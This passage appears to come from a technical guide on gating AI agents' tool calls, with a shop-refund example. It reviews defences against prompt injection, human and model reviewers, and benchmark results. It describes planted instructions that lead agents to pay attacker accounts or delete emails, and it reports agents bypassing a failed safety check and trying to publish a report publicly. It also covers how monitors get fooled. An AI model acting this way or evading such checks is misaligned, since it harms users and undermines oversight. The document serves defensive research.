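PACE matches values, so it detects a secret that the agent copies exactly or converts with one of a fixed set of encodings, but misses one that the agent paraphrases, translates or splits into pieces. FIDES labels everything the model writes after reading the secret, so it covers these cases but also restricts text unrelated to the secret.

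### Paying the bill in a file

Permissions and labels have the same difficulty when the user's request refers to outside text. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file called `bill-december-2023.txt`. Someone other than the user wrote the file, so its contents are untrusted. But the user has authorized the agent to take the recipient and amount from it, so a rule that untrusted text may never determine a recipient would block the payment the user asked for.

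ToolFence trusts the source that the user named. In the example of this bill, the instructions for the model that reviews individual calls authorise reading the file and paying the recipient and amount stated in it, but not paying an account that appears only in some other message. This stops a stranger who emails the agent a different account number. It doesn't help if the attacker wrote the bill, or if someone added a line to the file with Mallory's account, because a derived binding only confirms that the account number appeared in the named source. The permission also has to identify the file, because one that named only the file-reading tool would accept a number from any file the agent opened.

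FIDES blocks payments and changes to the user's details once the agent reads the file, because reading it makes the agent's context untrusted. Costa and colleagues count the resulting failures as intended behavior. But their test policies didn't check arguments, so an account number passed in an unopened variable could still have reached the payment tool. A stricter policy that also requires a trusted recipient would block that payment too.

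The loss in task completion is large in banking, where 44% of AgentDojo's tasks depend on what the agent reads. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 52.5% of banking tasks with its policies in force, while a simple agent with no checks completed 98.8%. Some of that gap comes from the model's errors in using variables, and a stronger model narrowed it.

A gate can also prompt the user for a decision. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent on top of FIDES that can ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which the system then treats as trusted. If an email contains ten tasks for the agent, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. But the endorsement covers everything in the email, including any instruction the user overlooked.

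| Answer | Account number from another message | Account number altered in the bill | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the named source | Refused | Paid | Little, since the task goes ahead |
| Refuse | Refused | Refused | The user has to pay the bill |
| Ask | Depends on the user noticing | Depends on the user noticing | An interruption, and the user's attention |

The shop can use different rules for different bills. If it has paid the supplier before, the gate can compare the account number in the file with the one in the shop's payment records, and pay without asking if they match. Then only the amount comes from the file, and a standing limit can cap it. If the supplier is new or the account has changed, the shop has no independent evidence that the number is right, so the gate should hold the payment and show the owner the account number, the file it came from, and any number the shop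 used last time.

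## Handling refusals, exceptions and human approval

When the gate refuses the $2,400 refund, the agent keeps running. The ticket is still open, and the agent's next call depends partly on the message it receives instead of a result.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when that message explains nothing. It ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first with full access and then with restricted network, file and administrator permissions. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so a blocked action looked like an ordinary software error. Some agents retried, some looked for another way, and some gave up. Under the strictest restrictions, the agents' completion rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and their costs rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. In most of the extra failures, the agent ran out of time or produced a wrong solution.

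Some of that loss was unavoidable because the restrictions made seven tasks impossible. The study also didn't test agents that received explanations, so it doesn't show how much a better message would help.

### What a refusal should contain

Agents that are told why an action was refused can often find an acceptable alternative. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can use a second model to review risky actions, and this reviewer gives a reason with each rejection. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's internal use, Codex then found an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. A similar reviewer in Claude Code returns the reason as the tool's result, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

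For the $2,400 refund, the shop's gate could return this:

```json
{
  "status": "refused",
  "reasons": [
    "amount is more than the $60.00 paid",
    "destination is not the original payment method"
  ],
  "allowed": "refund up to $60.00 to the card ending 4471",
  "otherwise": "pass the ticket to staff",
  "attempts_left": 2
}
```

The gate should build this message from fixed phrases and the shop's own records, because text copied from the refused call could repeat an attacker's instructions to the model. The message should also keep some reasons vague. For example, it shouldn't reveal how many refunds trigger a fraud check, because the agent may pass that on to the customer.

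Reporting a refusal as "temporarily unavailable" can prompt the agent to retry or switch tools. In the ToolPrivBench tests, temporary errors led agents to choose more powerful tools than they needed.

Claude Code stops relying on its reviewer after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and asks the user to decide. If no user is present, it ends the process. The shop should count all refusals for an order together, even when the calls have different arguments. If it counted only repeats of the same call, the agent could try $2,399, then $2,398, and so on without reaching the limit.

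### Other routes to the same effect

An agent that is refused may look for another way to do the same thing. Anthropic describes an agent that ran a deployment command, failed a safety check, and ran the command again with an option that skips the check. In another case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead, but the reviewer blocked the attempt (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

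A rule that names only the refund tool doesn't cover store credit or a reversed sale in the accounting system. The manifest records which tools pay money out, so the gate can cap their combined payouts for each order at what the customer paid. This also stops the agent from getting around the limit by splitting a large refund into several small ones.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide on agents' requests. They recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. The shop's staff need the same choice. Rejecting the amount of a refund should leave a smaller one possible, while ruling out compensation for an order should block every tool that could provide it.

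### Which calls to hold for a person

The gate should hold a call for human review only if a person could properly approve it. The $2,400 refund breaks the shop's policy no matter who approves it, so asking would only create a risk that someone approves it by mistake.

Reversibility is a good first test for deciding which calls a person should approve. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the project without review, because the user can inspect and undo those edits through version control. Its reviewer focuses on actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment.

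Amount and novelty further narrow which actions need approval. OpenAI sends a browser's first visit to a website for review, along with MCP calls whose annotations or settings require approval. The shop's first payment to a supplier is a similar case.

Suppose the shop lets its agent refund up to $100 per order without asking:

| Proposed call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $60 refund to the original card | Allow | Within the policy and the agent's limit |
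| $180 refund on a $180 order | Hold | Within the policy but over the agent's limit |
| First payment to a new supplier | Hold | New payee, and the shop may not recover the money |
| $2,400 refund on a $60 order | Refuse | Forbidden whoever approves it |

If nobody answers a held request in time, the gate should refuse it and leave the ticket with staff.

### How carefully people review

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier account. Most prompts concern safe commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they have something substantial to read.

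Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also ran the study to support a product that replaces these prompts. Still, the decline within a session is hard to explain without fatigue.

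NIST's *Back to the Future* compares repeated approval prompts to attacks in which criminals send a person login requests until the person approves one. Many users also turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage to files and found that user review contributed to 105. Of those 105, 80 involved users who had approved actions automatically, and 31 involved prompts that didn't make the effect clear.

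Asking people for approval less often doesn't guarantee that they'll make better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Prompts for excessive actions that people approved | Excessive actions blocked |
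|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.7% |
| A model first, then the person if it is unsure | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| The person's own rules, set in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

People in the last group could set each of four rules to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which mostly postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. Still, how well an "ask" rule protects the shop depends on the person who answers.

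### What the prompt should show

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether a better prompt helps. In their example, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so the problem is visible only in the file's history.

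Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

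The last prompt showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but not whether this broke the user's instruction. Its adjusted advantage over the full log was 7.9 percentage points, which could be chance because the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 worse. It didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, where both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests. The gain from the first prompt to the third is much larger, which is a good reason to show the original instruction and the relevant history as well as the call.

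### Approving one $180 refund

Suppose a customer paid $180 for a coffee machine on order A-1093 and writes that it arrived broken. The agent proposes a full refund to the card that paid, which ends in 9020. The gate holds the call because it exceeds the agent's $100 limit, and shows the manager this:

> Refund the full $180.00 for order A-1093 to the card used for payment, ending in 9020. The customer says the machine arrived broken. The shop has sent no earlier refund or replacement. The agent may refund up to $100.00 without approval.

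The gate takes all of this text from the shop's records, except the customer's claim. The agent shouldn't write it, because a misled agent could describe a different refund from the one it proposed.

If a manager's approval of a payment only lets the agent proceed, the agent could then send a different amount. Agenra, a gate by Shivakumar and colleagues, prevents this with one-use permits. A permit records the tool, the exact arguments, and the identity of the stored value behind each argument, and a protected call needs an unused permit that matches all of these. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) also ties an approval to the person, agent and session, so that another agent can't use it, and gives it an expiry time.

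With a permit for the $180 refund, the gate would treat the agent's next calls as follows:

| Next call | Result |
|---|---|
| $180 to the card ending 9020 | The gate marks the permit as spent, then sends the refund |
| $185 to the same card, before the first refund | Refused, because the amount doesn't match the permit and exceeds the price paid |
| $180 to another card, before the first refund | Refused, because the destination doesn't match the permit and breaks the policy |
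| The same $180 refund after it succeeds | Refused, because the permit is spent and the customer has already had the money |
| The same $180 refund after a timeout | Held until staff check with the payments company and give a new approval |

Agenra consumes permits, like quotas, before the tool runs and doesn't restore them after a failure, so an automatic retry can't trigger a second payment.

In Shivakumar and colleagues' report task, if the agent edits the summary for Alice after approval, the text no longer matches the permit. If the agent generates the summary again, it needs fresh approval even if the text is identical, because Agenra gives each result a new identity. This is stricter than comparing the text, but it ties the approval to the result the reviewer was asked about and its recorded sources. A second send also needs its own permit, even if the quota allows two.

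A permit doesn't override the other rules. If a reviewer approves sending Alice the raw report, Agenra still blocks the call because the approval doesn't make the report public. The manager's approval lifts the $100 limit for one refund but doesn't change where the money may go. A permit also can't control effects outside the call's recorded fields. Wang found that an approved command could start other programs whose effects weren't listed in the approval.

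### How many interruptions a secure design needs

Kolluri and colleagues measured how far better design can reduce these requests. Their agent, Prudentia, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, is the one built on FIDES that can ask a user to endorse untrusted data. For each run τ, they count v(τ), the number of calls that fail the policy and so need a person's approval. From this they calculate two measures over n tasks:

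HITL load = Σ v(τ<sub>i</sub>), summed over the tasks the agent completes

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τ<sub>i</sub>) ≤ k) / n

HITL stands for "human in the loop" and TCR for "task completion rate". TCR@0 is therefore the share of tasks the agent finishes without interrupting anyone. The results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini were:

| Agent | HITL load | TCR@0 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
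| Labels data and asks only when a call fails the policy | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

FIDES accounts for most of the reduction with this model. With o4-mini, Prudentia made a larger difference, cutting the load from 36.8 to 19.2, though it completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

Prudentia needs fewer approvals because it takes the policy into account when planning. Each tool's description specifies which calls the policy restricts. Before opening untrusted data, the model must give a reason and list its likely next calls. It can then request an endorsement, or open the data without one if no restricted call will follow. On WASP, a benchmark where agents comment and vote on websites, Prudentia needed no approvals because the tasks didn't depend on anything strangers had written there.

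No people took part in these tests. The researchers assumed that a person would approve every legitimate request and stop every attack, but the evidence on fatigue makes that doubtful. They also say their method replaces approval only as a defence against attacks. It wouldn't detect the mistake if the agent misread an honest ticket and proposed $180 when the customer wanted a spare part, so the shop would still want its $100 limit.

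An agent can also ask for approval less often if a system predicts the user's answer. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues used decisions from 205 people to train a system that predicted whether a user would share a piece of data. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time for high-confidence predictions. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, and a system trained on tired users' decisions will learn to approve requests as they did.

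### Using a model as the reviewer

Claude Code and Codex now give many of these decisions to a second model. Like ToolFence's reviewer for unforeseen steps, Claude Code's reviewer receives limited information. It gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent therefore can't sway it with a misleading explanation, and text injected into a web page doesn't reach it directly. But it also can't check whether the agent looked up an identifier or made it up.

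The shop would have to adapt this design, because its customers write to the agent directly. If the reviewer treated a customer's message as the user's authorisation, the customer could approve the $2,400 refund.

To keep costs down, Claude Code's reviewer first gives a one-word answer and reasons at length only about calls it would block. Anthropic tested both stages:

| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
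|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous calls missed, of 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed, of 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous calls. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the call. For example, it could take "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history.

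Codex's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, and caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. OpenAI's staff had to step in about 200 times less often than with manual approval. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers could still mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and that the reviewer offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its intent.

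| | Person | Model reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Sees | What the prompt shows, and knows what they wanted | In Claude Code, the user's messages and the tool calls |
| Costs | An interruption, with a median of 16 to 39 seconds in Hossain and colleagues' study | A few extra tokens for most calls |
| Typical mistake | Approves out of habit, more often as prompts accumulate | Takes a vague request as consent |

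In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers approved 800 of those and stopped only 6 that the model missed. Neither stopped the remaining 110.

These testers were answering a stream of routine prompts, so the result is little evidence of how a manager would perform when reviewing three large refunds a day with the order in front of them. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. The shop could use a model to screen the many small calls that its rules leave open, and have the manager review the few that exceed the agent's limits. The model could block a call or pass it to the manager, but only the manager could issue the permit for $180.

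## Testing the gate and reading published results

The shop's gate now relies on a manifest, rules, database lookups, permits and a log, and a fault in any of them could let a bad refund through. The shop can look for these faults before the agent handles real money. If it buys a gate instead, it has to judge the supplier's published results, and the same system can score very differently depending on who tests it and how.

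### A test plan for the shop

The shop should run its tests in a copy of its systems, with invented customers and a payments account that moves no real money. After each test it should check that account for refunds, because the agent's own report may be wrong.

| Test | What the shop does | What it should find |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate tasks | Runs the agent on old tickets, with and without the gate | The agent completes about as many tickets with the gate, and staff agree with the refusals |
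| Forbidden calls | Sends them to the gate from a script | The gate refuses all of them and allows similar calls that the policy permits |
| Attacks through content | Plants instructions in tickets, emails, tool results and tool descriptions | The account shows no forbidden refund |
| Other routes | Tries to issue a refund from the agent's environment without using the gate | The payments API rejects the request or never receives it |
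| Failure | Stops the decision service, delays or garbles its replies, and disconnects the log | No refund goes out, and the tickets reach staff |

The script's calls should include small variations on a permitted refund, since a rule that stops $2,400 may still have the wrong limit:

| Call | Expected result |
|---|---|
| $60.00 for order A-1047 to the card ending 4471 | Allow |
| $60.01 to the same card | Refuse |
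| $60.00 to the account ending 8812 | Refuse |
| $60.00 with no destination | Refuse |
| Two `amount` fields, one of 60 and one of 2,400 | Refuse |
| $60.00 for another customer's order | Refuse |
| Two $60.00 refunds for A-1047 at the same moment | Allow only one |
| $180.00 for order A-1093 with a spent permit | Refuse |

Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, ran a test of this kind on a gate that ties each approval to one exact request. In SecureClaw, a gateway writes out the complete request ρ in a fixed format, including the caller, session and recipient. It then computes

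h = HMAC-SHA256(k, Canon(ρ)),

a fingerprint that nobody can forge without the secret key k. The policy engine approves that fingerprint. A separate program, the executor, is the only one that can call outside services. It recomputes the fingerprint from the request it is about to send, and refuses if the two differ.

The researchers sent the executor 25 hostile requests, with altered recipients, approvals from other sessions, and expired, reused or missing approvals. It refused all 25 and allowed four legitimate requests. In a separate payment test, they also switched off the executor's check, and all four unauthorised payments went through, including one that an attacker had raised from $100 to $10,000. The shop should also run its tests with the gate off, to confirm that the gate is what blocks the hostile requests.

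Another useful control is to delete a rule and rerun the tests. If the shop deletes its rule on destinations and every test still passes, it needs more tests. Muruaga's gate, which forbids dangerous combinations of actions within a session, blocked all 544 data-theft cases in InjecAgent, a benchmark of injected tool calls. With one forbidden combination missing from the rules, 39.9% of the thefts succeeded.

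The tests with old tickets should also cover what the agent does after a refusal. When SecureClaw refuses a call, it returns a fixed message that suggests a safe next step, such as saving a draft. In 50 cases from Agent Security Bench, Ma and Schmid found that this message raised the share of tasks completed from 70% to 86%, and that no attack succeeded with or without it.

### Testing as if the model were compromised

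Planting an instruction in a ticket tests the model and the gate together. If the model ignores the instruction, as good models often do, the gate never receives the forbidden call and the shop learns nothing about the gate. Muruaga cites a contest held by the security company Gray Swan, in which all 13 leading models followed some injected instructions, but at rates of only 0.5% to 8.5%. At 0.5%, a test with 200 planted instructions would send the gate about one forbidden call.

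A low rate with today's model also doesn't mean the next model will have one. Muruaga therefore designed a test that didn't depend on the model choosing to make the attacker's call. After the agent's first legitimate call in an AgentDojo task, the test software inserted the call that the benchmark lists as the correct way to achieve the attacker's goal. The experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent and covered 609 pairings of a user's task with an attack.

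| Type of attack | Success without the gate | Success with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the area | 0% |
| Deleting or removing things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Changing records, such as calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The rates without the gate are below 100% because AgentDojo checks the final state of its simulated world, and some inserted calls had no useful effect. For example, the data to steal might not yet have been in the agent's context. Attempts to remove a Slack user always failed even without the gate, so the gate's 0% on those attacks is not evidence that it works.

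Eighteen attacks got past the gate:

| Inserted call | Cases | Why the gate allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Create a calendar event | 12 | The user's task also involved writing something |
| Change a scheduled payment | 2 | The same |
| Delete a file | 4 | The rules didn't forbid reading followed by deleting |

One more forbidden combination would have stopped the four deletions. The other 14 are harder to fix because this gate works with broad types of action, such as "read" and "write", and doesn't inspect arguments. The shop's $2,400 refund is the same type of action as the $60 refund, so a gate of this kind would need a separate check on the amount. Even with the full set of rules, 60.4% of InjecAgent's 510 single-call attacks got through, which shows how much this limitation matters.

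A test that inserts one call at a fixed point misses stronger attacks, since a compromised agent could mix good and bad calls over many turns or change its approach after each refusal. The shop should insert forbidden calls at several points in a ticket, including after a legitimate refund and after a refusal. It should also spread an attack over two sessions. Muruaga tested the gate with 24 hostile variations, and the only one that got through read the data in one session and sent it in another.

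### What AgentDojo measures

Many of the published results for agent gates come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and working tools in four simulated areas. Each area also has a list of attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every task with every goal in the same area and plants the attacker's instructions in data that the agent will read during the task.

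| Area | Ordinary tasks | Attacker's goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Workspace | 40 | 14 | 560 |

After each run, the benchmark's code checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved the goal. This gives three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking it.
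- Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task despite the planted instructions.
- The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker achieves the goal.

A gate that refused everything would have an attack success rate near zero, so this rate means little without the other two.

An overall rate also depends on the version of the benchmark. The table describes the newer version, which has 949 pairs. The older version, 1.1.2, has 629 because it includes only six attacker's goals for the workspace area. Workspace had the lowest attack success rate when Yu and colleagues ran their agent without the NOMOS gate, so the extra workspace pairs lower the average. The agent's rates for the four areas average about 21% when weighted by the newer version's pairs, and would average about 27% with the older version's if the workspace rate stayed the same.

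### Attempted, executed and reported attacks

An agent may attempt an attacker's call without the gate letting it run. A benchmark can also report a successful attack when no harmful call ran, or miss one that did. Yu and colleagues separated these outcomes for their gate, with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent:

| Area | Reported attack success | Pairs in which a malicious call ran | Reason for the difference |
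|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 0.0% | 0.0% | |
| Slack | 10.5% | 0.0% | The scorer counted calls that the gate had refused |
| Travel | 5.7% | 1.4% | Six attacks only needed the agent to write some text |
| Workspace | 0.4% | 0.0% | Two conversations grew too long for the model, and the benchmark counted them as successful attacks |

The Slack figure comes from 11 pairs in which the attacker wants the agent to invite a new user, add that user to a channel and then remove them. The final state could look unchanged, so AgentDojo checks the list of calls the agent made. The Llama agent attempted all three calls in each of the 11 pairs. The gate refused every call and the new user never joined, but AgentDojo still reported 11 successful attacks. With gemma-4-26B as the agent, the reported rate was zero because that model never attempted all three calls.

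The opposite error, recording a harmful attack as a failure, is more dangerous for a buyer. In eight workspace pairs, the gate allowed the agent to delete 37 of the user's emails on the attacker's instructions, including 13 in one run. The attacker also wanted information sent out, but the gate refused the calls to send it, so AgentDojo recorded the attacks as failures. The table's third column omits these cases too, because it includes only pairs that AgentDojo reported as successful attacks.

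The choice of denominator can also change a rate. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports in one place that its checks flagged 79.2% of harmless banking runs (19 of 24) and in another that they flagged 76.0% (19 of 25). One check alone flagged 11 of the 25, so readers also need to know whether a false-alarm rate covers one rule or all of them.

Testers should also state how they count crashed and missing runs. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* warns against counting missing runs as failed attacks, which would make a defence look better than it is. In their ToolFence tests, Li and colleagues counted an execution error as a failed task but not as a successful attack. That convention is reasonable, but it gives a defence that often crashes a low attack success rate, and only its poor task completion reveals the problem.

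### The same systems in different hands

Four teams have reported results for Progent, which checks each call against rules written by a person or a language model. Progent's developers report 0% for hand-written rules, according to Yu and colleagues' account of the Progent paper.

| Tested by | Agent's model | Rules | AgentDojo cases | Attack success, without → with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
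| Shi and colleagues, its developers | GPT-4o | Hand-written | All areas | 39.9% → 0% |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | Model-written | All areas | 39.9% → 1.0% |
| Yu and colleagues | gemma-4-26B | Model-written | Banking, 288 runs | 46.5% → 5.6% |
| Ma and Schmid | Not named (GPT-4o-mini in their main tests) | The released version, through an adapter | All areas, 629 pairs | 31.5% → 3.8% |
| Muruaga | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hand-written | All available areas, run twice | Not given → 0% |

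Both zeros come from hand-written rules, which fits the failures that Yu and colleagues examined. In their re-run, 12 of the 16 successful attacks came from two tasks, "pay the bill, like last month" and a request to pay a bill in a named file. The other four came from requests to refund someone in the transaction history. None of these requests contains an account number, so a model that writes rules from the request can't specify the recipient, and the rules allow a payment to the attacker's account. A person writing the rules could require a known payee.

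The choice of banking tasks therefore explains some of the gap between 1.0% and 5.6%. The model probably explains some too, because in this re-run the fairly small gemma model both acted as the agent and wrote the rules. Its rules were too strict for some tasks, so benign utility fell from 79.2% to 62.5%, whereas the Progent paper reports a fall in completed tasks from 79.4% to 76.3%.

Muruaga's result of zero successful attacks is weaker evidence for Progent than it looks, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have ignored many of the attacks without Progent. The test also used an earlier version of Progent that lacked the solver that checks whether a revised rule allows new calls, so a buyer of the current version would need a new test.

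The results for CaMeL, which plans each task as a program in advance, differ even more. Its main cost is in lost tasks:

| Tested by | Agent's model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its developers, as Yu and colleagues report | Headline configuration | 84% | 77% | 7 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-max | 66.3% | 43.1% | 23.2 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8% | 37.1% | 22.7 |
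| Ma and Schmid | Not named (GPT-4o-mini in their main tests) | 70.1% | 29.9% | 40.2 |

No attacks succeeded against CaMeL in either team's AgentDojo re-runs, so the disagreement is about usefulness. The model is a likely cause, because CaMeL needs one that can write a correct program for the whole task. Its developers' own results also varied by model, with losses of 3 to 32 points across six configurations. Li and colleagues used the same model for planning and for reading untrusted text. Ma and Schmid connected CaMeL to the benchmark through an adapter, which may have caused some failures. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

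Except for the developers' own figures, every result in these two tables comes from a team presenting a competing system. Such a team knows how to configure its own system well and has less reason to spend weeks tuning someone else's. The re-runs are still useful because a buyer's engineers won't be experts in the product either.

### How SecureClaw's scores changed

SecureClaw also hides sensitive data from the agent. When a tool returns a customer's record, the gateway stores it and gives the agent a reference and a short summary. In the summary, a code such as `EMAIL_REF_3` replaces the email address. The executor looks up the stored data only when it carries out an approved call.

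In their main tests with GPT-4o-mini, Ma and Schmid found:

| Measure | No defence | SecureClaw |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 31.5% | 0.6% (4 of 629) |
| AgentDojo ordinary tasks completed | 70.1% | 60.8% (59 of 97) |
| AgentLeak attack scenarios that leaked private data | 94.0% | 3.2% (16 of 496) |

All four successful AgentDojo attacks used an action the policy allowed. Three involved the wrong person or missing context, and one acted on the wrong object. Binding an approval to an exact request doesn't help if the policy should never have approved that request.

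AgentDojo's scorer checks for real addresses, so trusted code replaces SecureClaw's codes with the real values before scoring. When the researchers repeated the test to measure the effect of this replacement, the agent completed 55 of the 97 ordinary tasks with it and 45 without it. The adjustment is fair because a working product would also send the email to a real address, but it changed the score by more than the 9.3-point loss that SecureClaw caused in the main test. The repeat also recorded one successful attack, compared with four in the main test, although the configuration was meant to be the same.

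The AgentLeak result depends on the deployer marking the right fields as private. When Ma and Schmid left about 5% of those fields unmarked at random, private values leaked in 44 of 496 attack scenarios (8.9%). With 20% unmarked, they leaked in 85. Marking up to 20% of harmless fields as private caused no leaks in this test and had little effect on task completion, so when the shop is unsure about a field, marking it as private is the safer choice. The shop can run a similar test by removing labels from its manifest and checking which values leak.

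### What a result of zero means

Yu and colleagues' gate stopped every attack in 288 banking runs. If those runs were independent and the true attack success rate were p, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)<sup>288</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/288</sup> ≈ 1.0%

So even under ideal conditions, the result is compatible with one attack in a hundred succeeding. But the 288 runs are two repetitions of 144 pairs, and those pairs reuse nine attacker's goals. The bound changes a great deal with what counts as an independent trial:

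| Independent trials | Number | Upper bound after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 288 | 1.0% |
| Pairs of a task and a goal | 144 | 2.1% |
| Attacker's goals | 9 | 28% |

The last row is too pessimistic, because the same goal can lead to different calls in different tasks. But Yu and colleagues point out that seven of the nine goals depend on one question, whether the user named the recipient. The gate answered that question correctly many times, which is good evidence for that rule but almost no evidence about attacks that don't depend on it.

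Larger test sets can have the same weakness. No attack succeeded against SecureClaw in 2,000 cases from Agent Security Bench, and Ma and Schmid calculate a two-sided 95% interval for the attack success rate with an upper limit of 0.18%. But the cases use five styles of injected text, with 400 cases each, so they vary much less than 2,000 separate attacks would.

All of these bounds also hold only if future attacks resemble those in the test. A real attacker can study the gate, see what it refuses and try something else. Yu and colleagues ran 144 more pairs with what they call an adaptive attack, and the gate stopped them all. But without the gate, that attack succeeded less often than the standard one (34.7% compared with 46.5%), so it was not a severe test. The shop should give its testers the rules, the manifest and the refusal messages, and pay them to look for calls that the gate allows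 but the shop would not want. They might find, for example, that a customer can get a full refund by claiming that every item arrived broken.

The gate's effect on ordinary work is also uncertain. In banking, Yu and colleagues' gate reduced benign utility by 8.3 percentage points, but with only 16 tasks, the 95% interval ran from a loss of 20.8 points to a gain of 2.1. Repeating the same tasks would not add the variety the test lacks. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* properly averages repeated sessions within each task before comparing tasks, so repetitions don't count as new evidence.

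### Added delay and model calls

Published delays range from microseconds to more than a minute, partly because researchers time different things.

| System | What the time covers | Time | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' gate | One decision | 0.003 ms on average | None |
| Muruaga's gate | One decision | 0.05 ms median | None |
| SecureClaw | One policy check, including the gateway | 15 ms on average | None |
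| Yu and colleagues' gate | An airline conversation | 21.3 s, up from 20.1 s | None |
| A model judging each state-changing call | An airline conversation | 37.1 s, up from 20.1 s | 1.4 per conversation |
| ToolFence | An AgentDojo task | 10.3 s, up from 6.3 s | 0.9 reviews per task in a separate test, plus drafting the permissions |
| CaMeL | An AgentDojo task | 81.7 s, up from 6.3 s | Repeated calls to write and run the program |

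The first three times leave out the agent's model and any network between separate machines. The time for SecureClaw's check rises to 149 ms if the deployer splits it between two services so that neither sees the whole request. That is still short compared with the 500 to 2,000 ms that Ma and Schmid give for a model's response.

Model calls add more delay, depending on how many the design requires. Li and colleagues found that a model judging every proposed call made 2.8 judgments per task and multiplied the running time by 3.6. ToolFence needed 0.9 reviews per task and multiplied the running time by 1.8. Without approvals saved from earlier sessions, it needed 1.8 reviews per task. A supplier's figure may therefore describe a system that has already saved many approvals, and a new installation could be slower in its first weeks.

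Approvals also take people's time. Shi and colleagues found that 6% of Progent's rule changes on AgentDojo allowed new calls and so needed approval. Muruaga's gate, which holds some calls for a person to approve, lowered the share of tasks completed under attack by 8.6 percentage points when the test software approved those calls, and by 13.9 points when nobody did. A supplier who quotes the smaller loss should also say how many approvals it required.

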